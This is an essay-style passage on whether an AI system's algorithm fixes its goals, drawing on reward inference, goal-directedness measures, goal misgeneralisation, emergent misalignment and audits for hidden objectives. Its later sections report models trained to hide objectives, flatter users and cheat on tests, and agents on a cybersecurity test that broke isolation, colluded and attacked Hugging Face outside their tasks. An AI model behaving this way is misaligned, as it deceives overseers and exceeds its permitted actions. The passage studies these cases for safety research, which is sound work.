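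The argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct description and every other description is very long. The proof therefore covers only languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct description of a human is more complicated than the empty descriptions, because it has to specify which of our choices are mistakes. One such mistake is letting irrelevant numbers affect how much we will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

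The choice matters for building machines that help people get what they want. A machine might watch someone who always goes to B and infer a reward of −1 for each move into B. If it then tried to maximise that reward on the person's behalf, it would take them to A. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, which it cannot learn from observation alone. Since people often agree about each other's desires and mistakes, they must share some of these assumptions.

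### Reading the algorithm backwards

For a person, we can usually observe only behaviour, but we can inspect an AI system's program. This would help us decide between some of the four descriptions of the robot. The policy shows what the planner does with the actual reward. If the program stores the reward separately, we can change it and see what the planner does with other rewards. A robot that calculates its route from stored rewards will go to A if we swap the rewards for the two rooms, which shows that its planner doesn't ignore the reward. If the robot follows a stored instruction to go to B, there is no reward to swap. The program would also show whether the stored rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 or the shaped 10, 0, 0 and −10, which we can't learn from the policy.

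Even if we know the whole program, we can read every stored value with its sign reversed. Suppose the robot is in A, with the old rewards. It calculates that going to B is worth 10 and staying is worth 9, and chooses the larger number. These numbers are patterns of voltage in the machine, so we can equally read them as −10 and −9 and say that the robot chooses the smaller number. The calculation works on either reading. On the ordinary reading, the value of a move is its reward plus 0.9 times the largest value available next, so going to B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. On the reversed reading, it is the negative reward plus 0.9 times the smallest value available next, or −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. The same device both maximises R and minimises −R, and both descriptions still predict its response if we change the stored rewards. Similarly, an AND gate becomes an OR gate when we swap 0 and 1.

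Several things might favour one reading over the other. The reversed reading is sometimes more complicated, though this is weak evidence about a machine's goals. If a program multiplies two stored values, such as 2 and 3, the reversed reading has to multiply −2 by −3 and get −6, which requires an extra change of sign. The robot's program never multiplies two stored values. The programmer may have called the values "rewards", but renaming them "costs" and replacing the search for the largest with a search for the smallest would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. The robot's history could show that training favoured moves into B, but the robot is good at getting to B under both descriptions.

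This agreement suggests that the problem is how we connect rewards to goals. "Maximises R" and "minimises −R" conflict only if we assume that a system always wants high reward, even when its planner seeks low reward. If a system's goal is instead the outcome it reliably acts to bring about, both readings imply that the robot's goal is to be in B. That rule seems reasonable, but it is our assumption rather than part of the program.

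The sign-reversal case does not by itself show that the algorithm underdetermines the goal. An exact copy of the robot would allow the same two readings, just as a copy of Shagrir's device would still be both an AND gate and an OR gate.

### Formal versions of the intentional stance

Several researchers have tried to make Dennett's idea precise. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) combine a goal and a set of beliefs in a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that responds to the agent's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the agent may be unable to see. We may attribute the beliefs and the goal to a system if its policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The teleo-environment need not resemble the system's real environment.

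This test excludes very little, because every system passes it for some teleo-environment, and every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for at least one. In one such environment, success becomes impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it actually does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an environment would usefully explain anyone's behaviour, but their framework does not rank one attribution above another.

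Their approach also shows how beliefs and goals can trade off against each other. An agent's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to room X. Otherwise the move fails and takes it to room Y. The agent cannot tell which room it is in. Turning left brings success in X, and turning right brings success in Y. If the agent needs to succeed only once, it should turn right, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer would predict the same behaviour by saying that the agent thinks it is probably in X but cares only about the case where it is in Y, or by saying that it simply believes it is in Y.

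MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. They compare the agent with a series of models that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision between k options, the score is

max over β of E[log q_β(action)] − log(1/k)

Here q_β(action) is the probability the model assigns to the agent's action, E is the average over the agent's behaviour, and β measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour actions that serve the goal. Subtracting log(1/k) compares the model with random guessing.

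In their example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also does so 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and for random guessing it is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

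A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues find this acceptable, since a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is not doing so by accident. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. This would give a reward and its opposite different scores, using the same rule that connects goals with success.

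The score can favour a goal other than the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff along one edge, enlarging the target area each time. As the target grew, the score for the true goal fell, because an agent could more easily reach the target by chance. The highest score they found for any goal stayed high. The agents went to the nearest part of the target, so a reward for reaching only that part predicted their behaviour better than the reward used to calculate the policies.

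For a related reason, a means can look like a goal. Suppose a heating robot can affect tomorrow's temperature only by setting a dial tonight. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such a robot must score at least as highly for pursuing the dial setting as for pursuing the temperature. Its behaviour therefore gives no reason to say that it cares about warmth and not just the dial's position.

The result also depends on which outcomes we measure. If we count an agent's own actions as outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would therefore learn little by measuring how far a language model pursues goals about the text it produces. They think reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might identify the right outcomes, but that behavioural methods are more practical for now.

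Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these choices prevent any objective measurement of goal-directedness. We can always describe a goal in more detail. A tennis player, for example, might want to win, or to win within a certain time. Other agents add a further difficulty, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese in front of a rival might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a system fits the model we use to describe it.

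Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. To call something an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, whether it is the source of its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call a set of these decisions a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, unless our frame excludes goals of that sort. They compare choosing a frame with choosing between Marr's levels or Dennett's stances. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

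Both papers are right that the answer depends on choices that the system doesn't determine, just as a car's speed depends on what we measure it against. But two observers who make the same choices should get the same result, such as the mouse's score of 0.19. We have no agreed reason to prefer one set of choices when we ask what a system's goals really are.

One alternative is to look for beliefs in the system's internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine and a decision problem in which some facts are hidden from it. They ask whether the machine's internal states can be consistently read as beliefs about those facts, and whether it acts optimally given those beliefs and the goal. Two machines with the same policy might get different results. But McGregor and colleagues report that an earlier test for such beliefs was fairly easy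 to pass, and that more than one reading of the same machine can pass it.

### Norms of interpretation

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked how we could understand a complete stranger, which Donald Davidson called "radical interpretation" in 1973. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour. Davidson thought the interpreter must assume that the stranger is largely consistent and has mostly true beliefs, since otherwise any action would fit almost any combination of beliefs and desires. For example, the robot's behaviour would fit a desire to be in A if it falsely believed that the door to B led to A.

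In his 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. These facts include facts about Karl's brain, which Davidson does not allow as evidence. Lewis still needs principles to get from the physical facts to Karl's mind. The beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and be ones that a person with his history could sensibly have.

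Chalmers describes a third version for AI, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter knows a system's algorithm, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment, and tries to work out the system's beliefs and goals from them. Engineers have much of this information about an AI system, but nobody has it about Karl. He suggests that a thermostat could represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, in a sense that does not require a mind.

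One principle Chalmers discusses is that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. He thinks this is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so he expects it to apply even to AI systems whose psychology is quite unlike ours. The principle determines the sign of the robot's goal. If the robot has true beliefs about the doors and always goes to B, it wants to be in B, whichever way we read its stored values. But whether the robot values arriving in B or being there remains undetermined. Chalmers notes that principles based on how a system uses its states often leave such questions open.

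Lewis's requirement of sensible desires would exclude more, but it is harder to justify for AI. We have some idea what a person with Karl's life might want, but an AI system might have goals that no person would have. A rule that excluded strange goals would make us miss the ones we most need to find.

Another approach scores each possible goal. Caspar Oesterheld's 2016 proposal, cited by MacDermott and colleagues, combines the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem in simple simulated worlds. A goal gets a higher probability if it was plausible to begin with and if a system with that goal would probably resemble the one we observe. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way to score goals against an agent's program. Her score favours simple goals that few other policies would achieve as well as the agent's own.

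A maze shows roughly how such methods work. Suppose a mouse chooses left or right at each of ten forks, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes leads to the cheese. If the mouse reaches the cheese, the goal of reaching it explains a one-in-1,024 result, which is worth 10 bits. If that goal takes 4 bits to describe, its net score is 6 bits. The goal of making exactly those ten turns explains the route equally well but takes about 10 bits to describe, so its net score is about zero. The zero reward also gains nothing, because all 1,024 routes satisfy it.

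A goal of avoiding the cheese does badly too, because every other route would have achieved it. Simplicity helps here because the maze calculation assumes that the mouse is trying to achieve its goal. It did not help Armstrong and Mindermann, because they also allowed planners that minimise or ignore the reward.

All these approaches add something to the facts about the system:

| Approach | Facts about the system | What it adds |
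|---|---|---|
| McGregor and colleagues | Policy | Optimal action, with no ranking of goals |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Policy, and how the environment responds to it | A model of imperfect agents and a choice of outcomes |
| Biehl and Virgo | Internal states and how they change | A decision problem and a reading of the states as beliefs |
| Davidson | Behaviour | Consistency and mostly true beliefs |
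| Lewis | All physical facts | Good reasons and sensible desires |
| Chalmers | Algorithm and computational states, plus surroundings | A principle connecting beliefs, desires and actions |
| Kosoy | Program | A preference for simple goals that the agent achieves unusually well |

Adding assumptions need not prevent the algorithm from fixing the goal if we apply the same assumptions to every system. Two exact copies would then receive the same goal, provided that the method uses nothing outside them. Chalmers's method also uses the surroundings, in case content depends on them, as Burge held. Suppose a robot fetches water on Earth, and an exact copy fetches the chemically different "water" of Twin Earth. If the first robot's goal is to fetch water, its copy has a different goal. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes we could describe both robots' goal as fetching "the clear liquid around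 here". This description would also better predict what the first robot would do if someone moved it to Twin Earth, where it would fill its bucket as before.

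## Goals represented inside an AI system

The 2019 LessWrong post compares goals to the programs that run on a computer to support its claim that algorithms don't restrict goals. Researchers can test that comparison by changing part of a trained network and seeing whether it starts to pursue a different goal.

### The story of the special-purpose chips

The post's author, romeostevensit, imagines a world that has just invented computers. People there worry that the machines will do great harm. They have little theory of algorithms, so they try to control the hardware. They invent application-specific chips, each of which runs only one algorithm, and hope to build in the good algorithms and make the bad ones impossible to run. They still worry that someone clever will put a permitted chip to a bad use. According to romeostevensit, we find this plan absurd because hardware leaves open which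 algorithm it runs, and people may be making the same mistake one level up when they try to control goals through algorithms. The argument runs as follows:

1. Hardware does not restrict which programs run on it.
2. Algorithms stand to goals as hardware stands to programs.
3. So algorithms do not restrict goals, and however cleverly we combine them, we get only weak guarantees about what the resulting system will pursue.

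The claim about hardware is true of general-purpose computers, within limits of speed and memory, but false of the chips in the story. A chip wired only to add prices cannot run a word processor, so its hardware fixes its algorithm. Thieves could still use the chip to total their takings, which is the kind of use that worries the people in the story. But this shows only that the chip's use is open, even though its algorithm is fixed.

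The comparison between goals and programs works fairly well for a general procedure such as the route-finder, which needs a target much as a computer needs a program, although the route-finder accepts only some kinds of target. The comparison fails once C1 is stored in the route-finder, because the algorithm is then fully specified, like a computer with a program already loaded, and always heads for C1. The only thing it doesn't determine is why anyone wants to get to C1, just as the chip doesn't determine whose money it is adding.

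The conclusion about weak guarantees therefore doesn't follow for a finished system, though it is more plausible for the methods people use to build one. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. This is a general procedure whose inputs include the reward and the training environment, so we can infer very little about what a trained agent will pursue just from knowing that a laboratory used it. But the trained agent runs its own algorithm, with every weight set, and that algorithm can settle what the training method left open. We may still have only weak guarantees about it, because it is hard to work out what billions of weights will do. Better tools could help with that difficulty, but not if the finished algorithm placed no restriction on goals.

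The author labels the post speculative and ends it by hoping for a theory of intentions comparable to Claude Shannon's theory of information, with a way to measure the distance between two intentions. We might learn from such a measure how much it matters whether an agent is aiming at A3 or C1, but we would still need a way to find out which it is aiming at.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar-sounding claim in 2012, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, if a chess program rates positions and looks for moves that lead to highly rated ones, a programmer can reverse the ratings, and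 the program will then search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. It gives us reason not to infer a system's goals from its capability, but it does not imply that an algorithm leaves its goal undetermined. The two chess programs store opposite ratings, so each program can fix its own aim even though its skill does not. Someone who thought that every complete algorithm fixes its goal could therefore accept the whole thesis.

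Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise that a cruel or pointless goal is not worth pursuing and give it up. On some views of morality, nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Bostrom replies that his thesis concerns intelligence only in the sense of skill at achieving goals. A planner could predict that people will condemn its plan and use that prediction only to find a better way to achieve its goal. If understanding morality takes a further ability that also changes what an agent wants, an agent could plan very well without that ability.

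This reply supports a claim about which combinations of skill and goal are possible, not about which ones training tends to produce. A training method might link the two closely.

### What the CoinRun agent learned

People mean several things by the goal of a trained system. The designer's intention is what the people who built the system wanted it to do. The training objective is the score that training increases. The learned objective is whatever the trained system itself aims at, if it aims at anything. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a system that has learned to search for good actions, and described how its learned objective could differ from the training objective. A common analogy is with evolution, which favoured people who had more descendants, although most people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

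In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a gap of this kind in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but it seemed to pursue something other than the reward.

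The coin had some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent got it somewhat more often than a player who could not see it would by accident. When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for a coin anywhere.

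The agent was trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The reward was for the coin, but the actor had learned to go right and the critic had apparently learned to value the end wall, so "the far end" does not quite describe what the agent had learned either. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. They then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far.

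The training levels left open which policy the agent would learn, because an agent heading for the coin would have scored the same on them as one that simply went right. Once the agent was trained, its weights fixed what it would do about a coin in the middle of a level, even before anyone put one there.

We need some principle of interpretation to infer a goal from the policy. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some reward and if it were following a rule with no aim. On a small grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably went to the place where its target used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new place.

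The answer is different under a theory that bases functions on history. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has applied this kind of theory to machine learning, with training in the role that natural selection plays for organs. Training strengthened the CoinRun agent's moves because they led to coins, so under this theory the moves are for getting coins. Running past a coin is then a failure, as it is when a frog snaps at a pellet instead of a fly.

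The historical answer depends on facts that the agent's algorithm does not contain. Suppose a second laboratory trains an agent on the same levels, with the same starting weights and the same random choices. Its game gives 10 points for reaching the last square, where a coin happens to lie as decoration. Every image, move and reward is the same in both laboratories, so the two agents have identical weights after training. When someone moves the coins, both agents run past them. The first laboratory's agent has failed, while the second laboratory's agent has done what its designers wanted. If a function depends on what the reward was for, the agents have different purposes even though their algorithms are identical. This difference doesn't matter for predicting what they will do, because they would behave identically in every level.

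### Personas and narrow fine-tuning

A small amount of training can change a language model's behaviour on many unrelated topics. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave already trained models further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It affected 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

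Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's activity on the answer therefore came from the description of the speaker. These differences lay mostly along a few directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. Nadaf extracted such directions for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and they overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

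Nadaf then tested whether these directions cause misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to other questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, none of its answers were misaligned, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

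This is good evidence that the directions affect misalignment in the one model studied. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal may have blocked more than a persona. Nadaf's fine-tuning on code did not reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. Insecure code led to misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time, and the teaching version between 4.5% and 8.0%.

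In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar effects in four models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened interpretable features connected with sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people ask models to play to get round their safety training. Adjusting a single feature could make up to 62% of an ordinary model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. Miles Wang and colleagues had earlier found a "toxic persona" feature (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), and that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to it.

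Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did. The form of the training data evidently matters as well as its content.

A persona is not quite a goal, because a model that answers like a villain may be imitating a way of talking without acting to bring anything about. The persona may also be inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems, so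 a model's description of its own aims can be wrong.

These experiments support part of romeostevensit's claim, because much of a language model can serve either a helpful assistant or a villain. But the parts that determine which one it serves also belong to the algorithm. When researchers strengthen the toxic persona, they change the algorithm, so the original and modified models are not one algorithm with two goals.

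### Steering a network through a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a much smaller network, with 3.5 million weights, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at some point. They used three distances, including the distance from that point to the cheese, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network therefore seems to pursue different things in different mazes, depending partly on how close the cheese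 is.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

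They could also steer the network by setting one of its 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value. The network then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location. Moving the real cheese was more effective, which suggests that other parts of the network also represent its location.

Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of the network's goal, but we could equally say they represent where the cheese is. Tricking a mouse about where its cheese is changes its route without changing what it wants, and editing the channels may do the same to the network. The network's preference for nearby cheese over the corner might come from how its later parts use the channels. The experiment shows that researchers can find and change something that controls where the network goes, but not whether that something is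 the network's goal or its information about the maze.

### The weights and the context

A language model's behaviour also depends on its context, all the text it has received so far, including any instructions and its own earlier output. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictitious AI with a hidden behaviour. They trained some of these copies on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4. When they tested the models, they began with an instruction that the model was PRISM-4 but did not mention the behaviour, which the model had learned in training.

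Sometimes the effect of context is more worrying. *AuditBench* includes models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models, trained by Dubiński and colleagues, that are misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts appear. Further training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models were still misaligned when prompts resembled the original training.

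A language model's algorithm could be its weights alone or its weights together with its context. Suppose two copies of a model help people book trains, and one is told to find the cheapest ticket to Leeds while the other is told to find the fastest train. If the algorithm is the weights alone, the copies share an algorithm but have different goals, so the algorithm doesn't fix the goal. If the algorithm also includes the instruction as a stored value, the copies run different algorithms, and the example doesn't show that algorithms leave goals open. This choice resembles the one about whether the route-finder's target is part of its algorithm.

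The weights alone fix something important about a model's goals, because they determine how it would respond to every possible context, and so which instructions it would follow or refuse. This is what matters most to a company deciding whether to publish the weights, since users will be able to supply any context they like. For someone supervising one agent on one task, the weights and context together are more informative. The context grows as the agent works, so the agent may start pursuing a new goal partway through the task without any change in its weights.

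### Audits for hidden objectives

If a model's weights and context fix what it will do, investigators might be able to find out what it is aiming at. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this by training a model to have a hidden objective. The model learned to get high scores in ways its designers had not intended, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

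Sheshadri and colleagues made such tests easier to repeat. They trained models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or inventing references about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models. They measured each model's behaviour in 50 scenarios, and all 56 showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

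The investigator was itself an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold conversations with the model under investigation, and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the tools used a second AI model to write many prompts, and gave the investigator all the replies. The success rates for five of the set-ups were:

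| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues pieces of plain text written by a second model | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, from prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
| The target continues the openings of replies written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Changing the target's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Looking inside the models helped less than we might expect. In some models sceptical of AI regulation, a tool that picks out interpretable features raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 in 16 investigations, but having the target model continue openings written by a second model led to 15 successes without access to the target's internal activity. In models that cheated on programming tests, the same tool pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator did not work out what this meant.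 Trying to make models more honest sometimes led them to report misbehaviour they did not exhibit, and the investigator wasted time following up these false reports.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the hidden behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. Both groups had the hidden behaviours, but they were easier for the investigator to recover in one than in the other. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025, so a stronger investigator would probably do better.

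The results of both audits could be checked because someone knew what they had trained into the model, but investigators of an ordinary model have no known answer to compare with. Many of the 14 behaviours are habits, which may be easier to recognise than an aim that leads to different actions in different circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behaviour produced by deliberate, narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

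### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

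Ajeya Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she first assumed the agents wanted the answers. The attack fits both that goal and the goal of learning about the scorer. The investigators used the agents' messages and written reasoning to decide between them. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they had already found another way to get the answers. However, they believed the scorer would reject any answer not reached in the intended way. Stealing answers would not have helped an agent with this belief, but information about the scorer might have.

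As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set the scorer up to make this check. An interpreter who followed Davidson in assuming that the agents' beliefs were mostly true might have got their goal wrong. The investigators used the agents' reasoning to attribute a specific false belief to them, and with it a goal that explained the attack.

Finding out about the scorer was presumably a means to some further goal. For an agent with an impossible task, that goal might have been a passing score. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help others, which the goal of passing their own test does not explain. Wijk and colleagues also attribute to the agents a general inclination to help their peers. Over 90% of the agents active in the discussion shortly before the attack quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their tasks.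 Their context included what they had read from other agents, so agents with the same weights might have behaved differently if they had never found the discussion.

The investigators had a few days to examine about 1,300 long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that this model was one of those that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have. They also could not run new tests on the main model involved. And because an agent produces its own written reasoning, that reasoning may not give the real causes of its actions.

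According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to cover either question. The records of this attack mainly show what the agents did during it, although their weights also determine what they would do in other circumstances.
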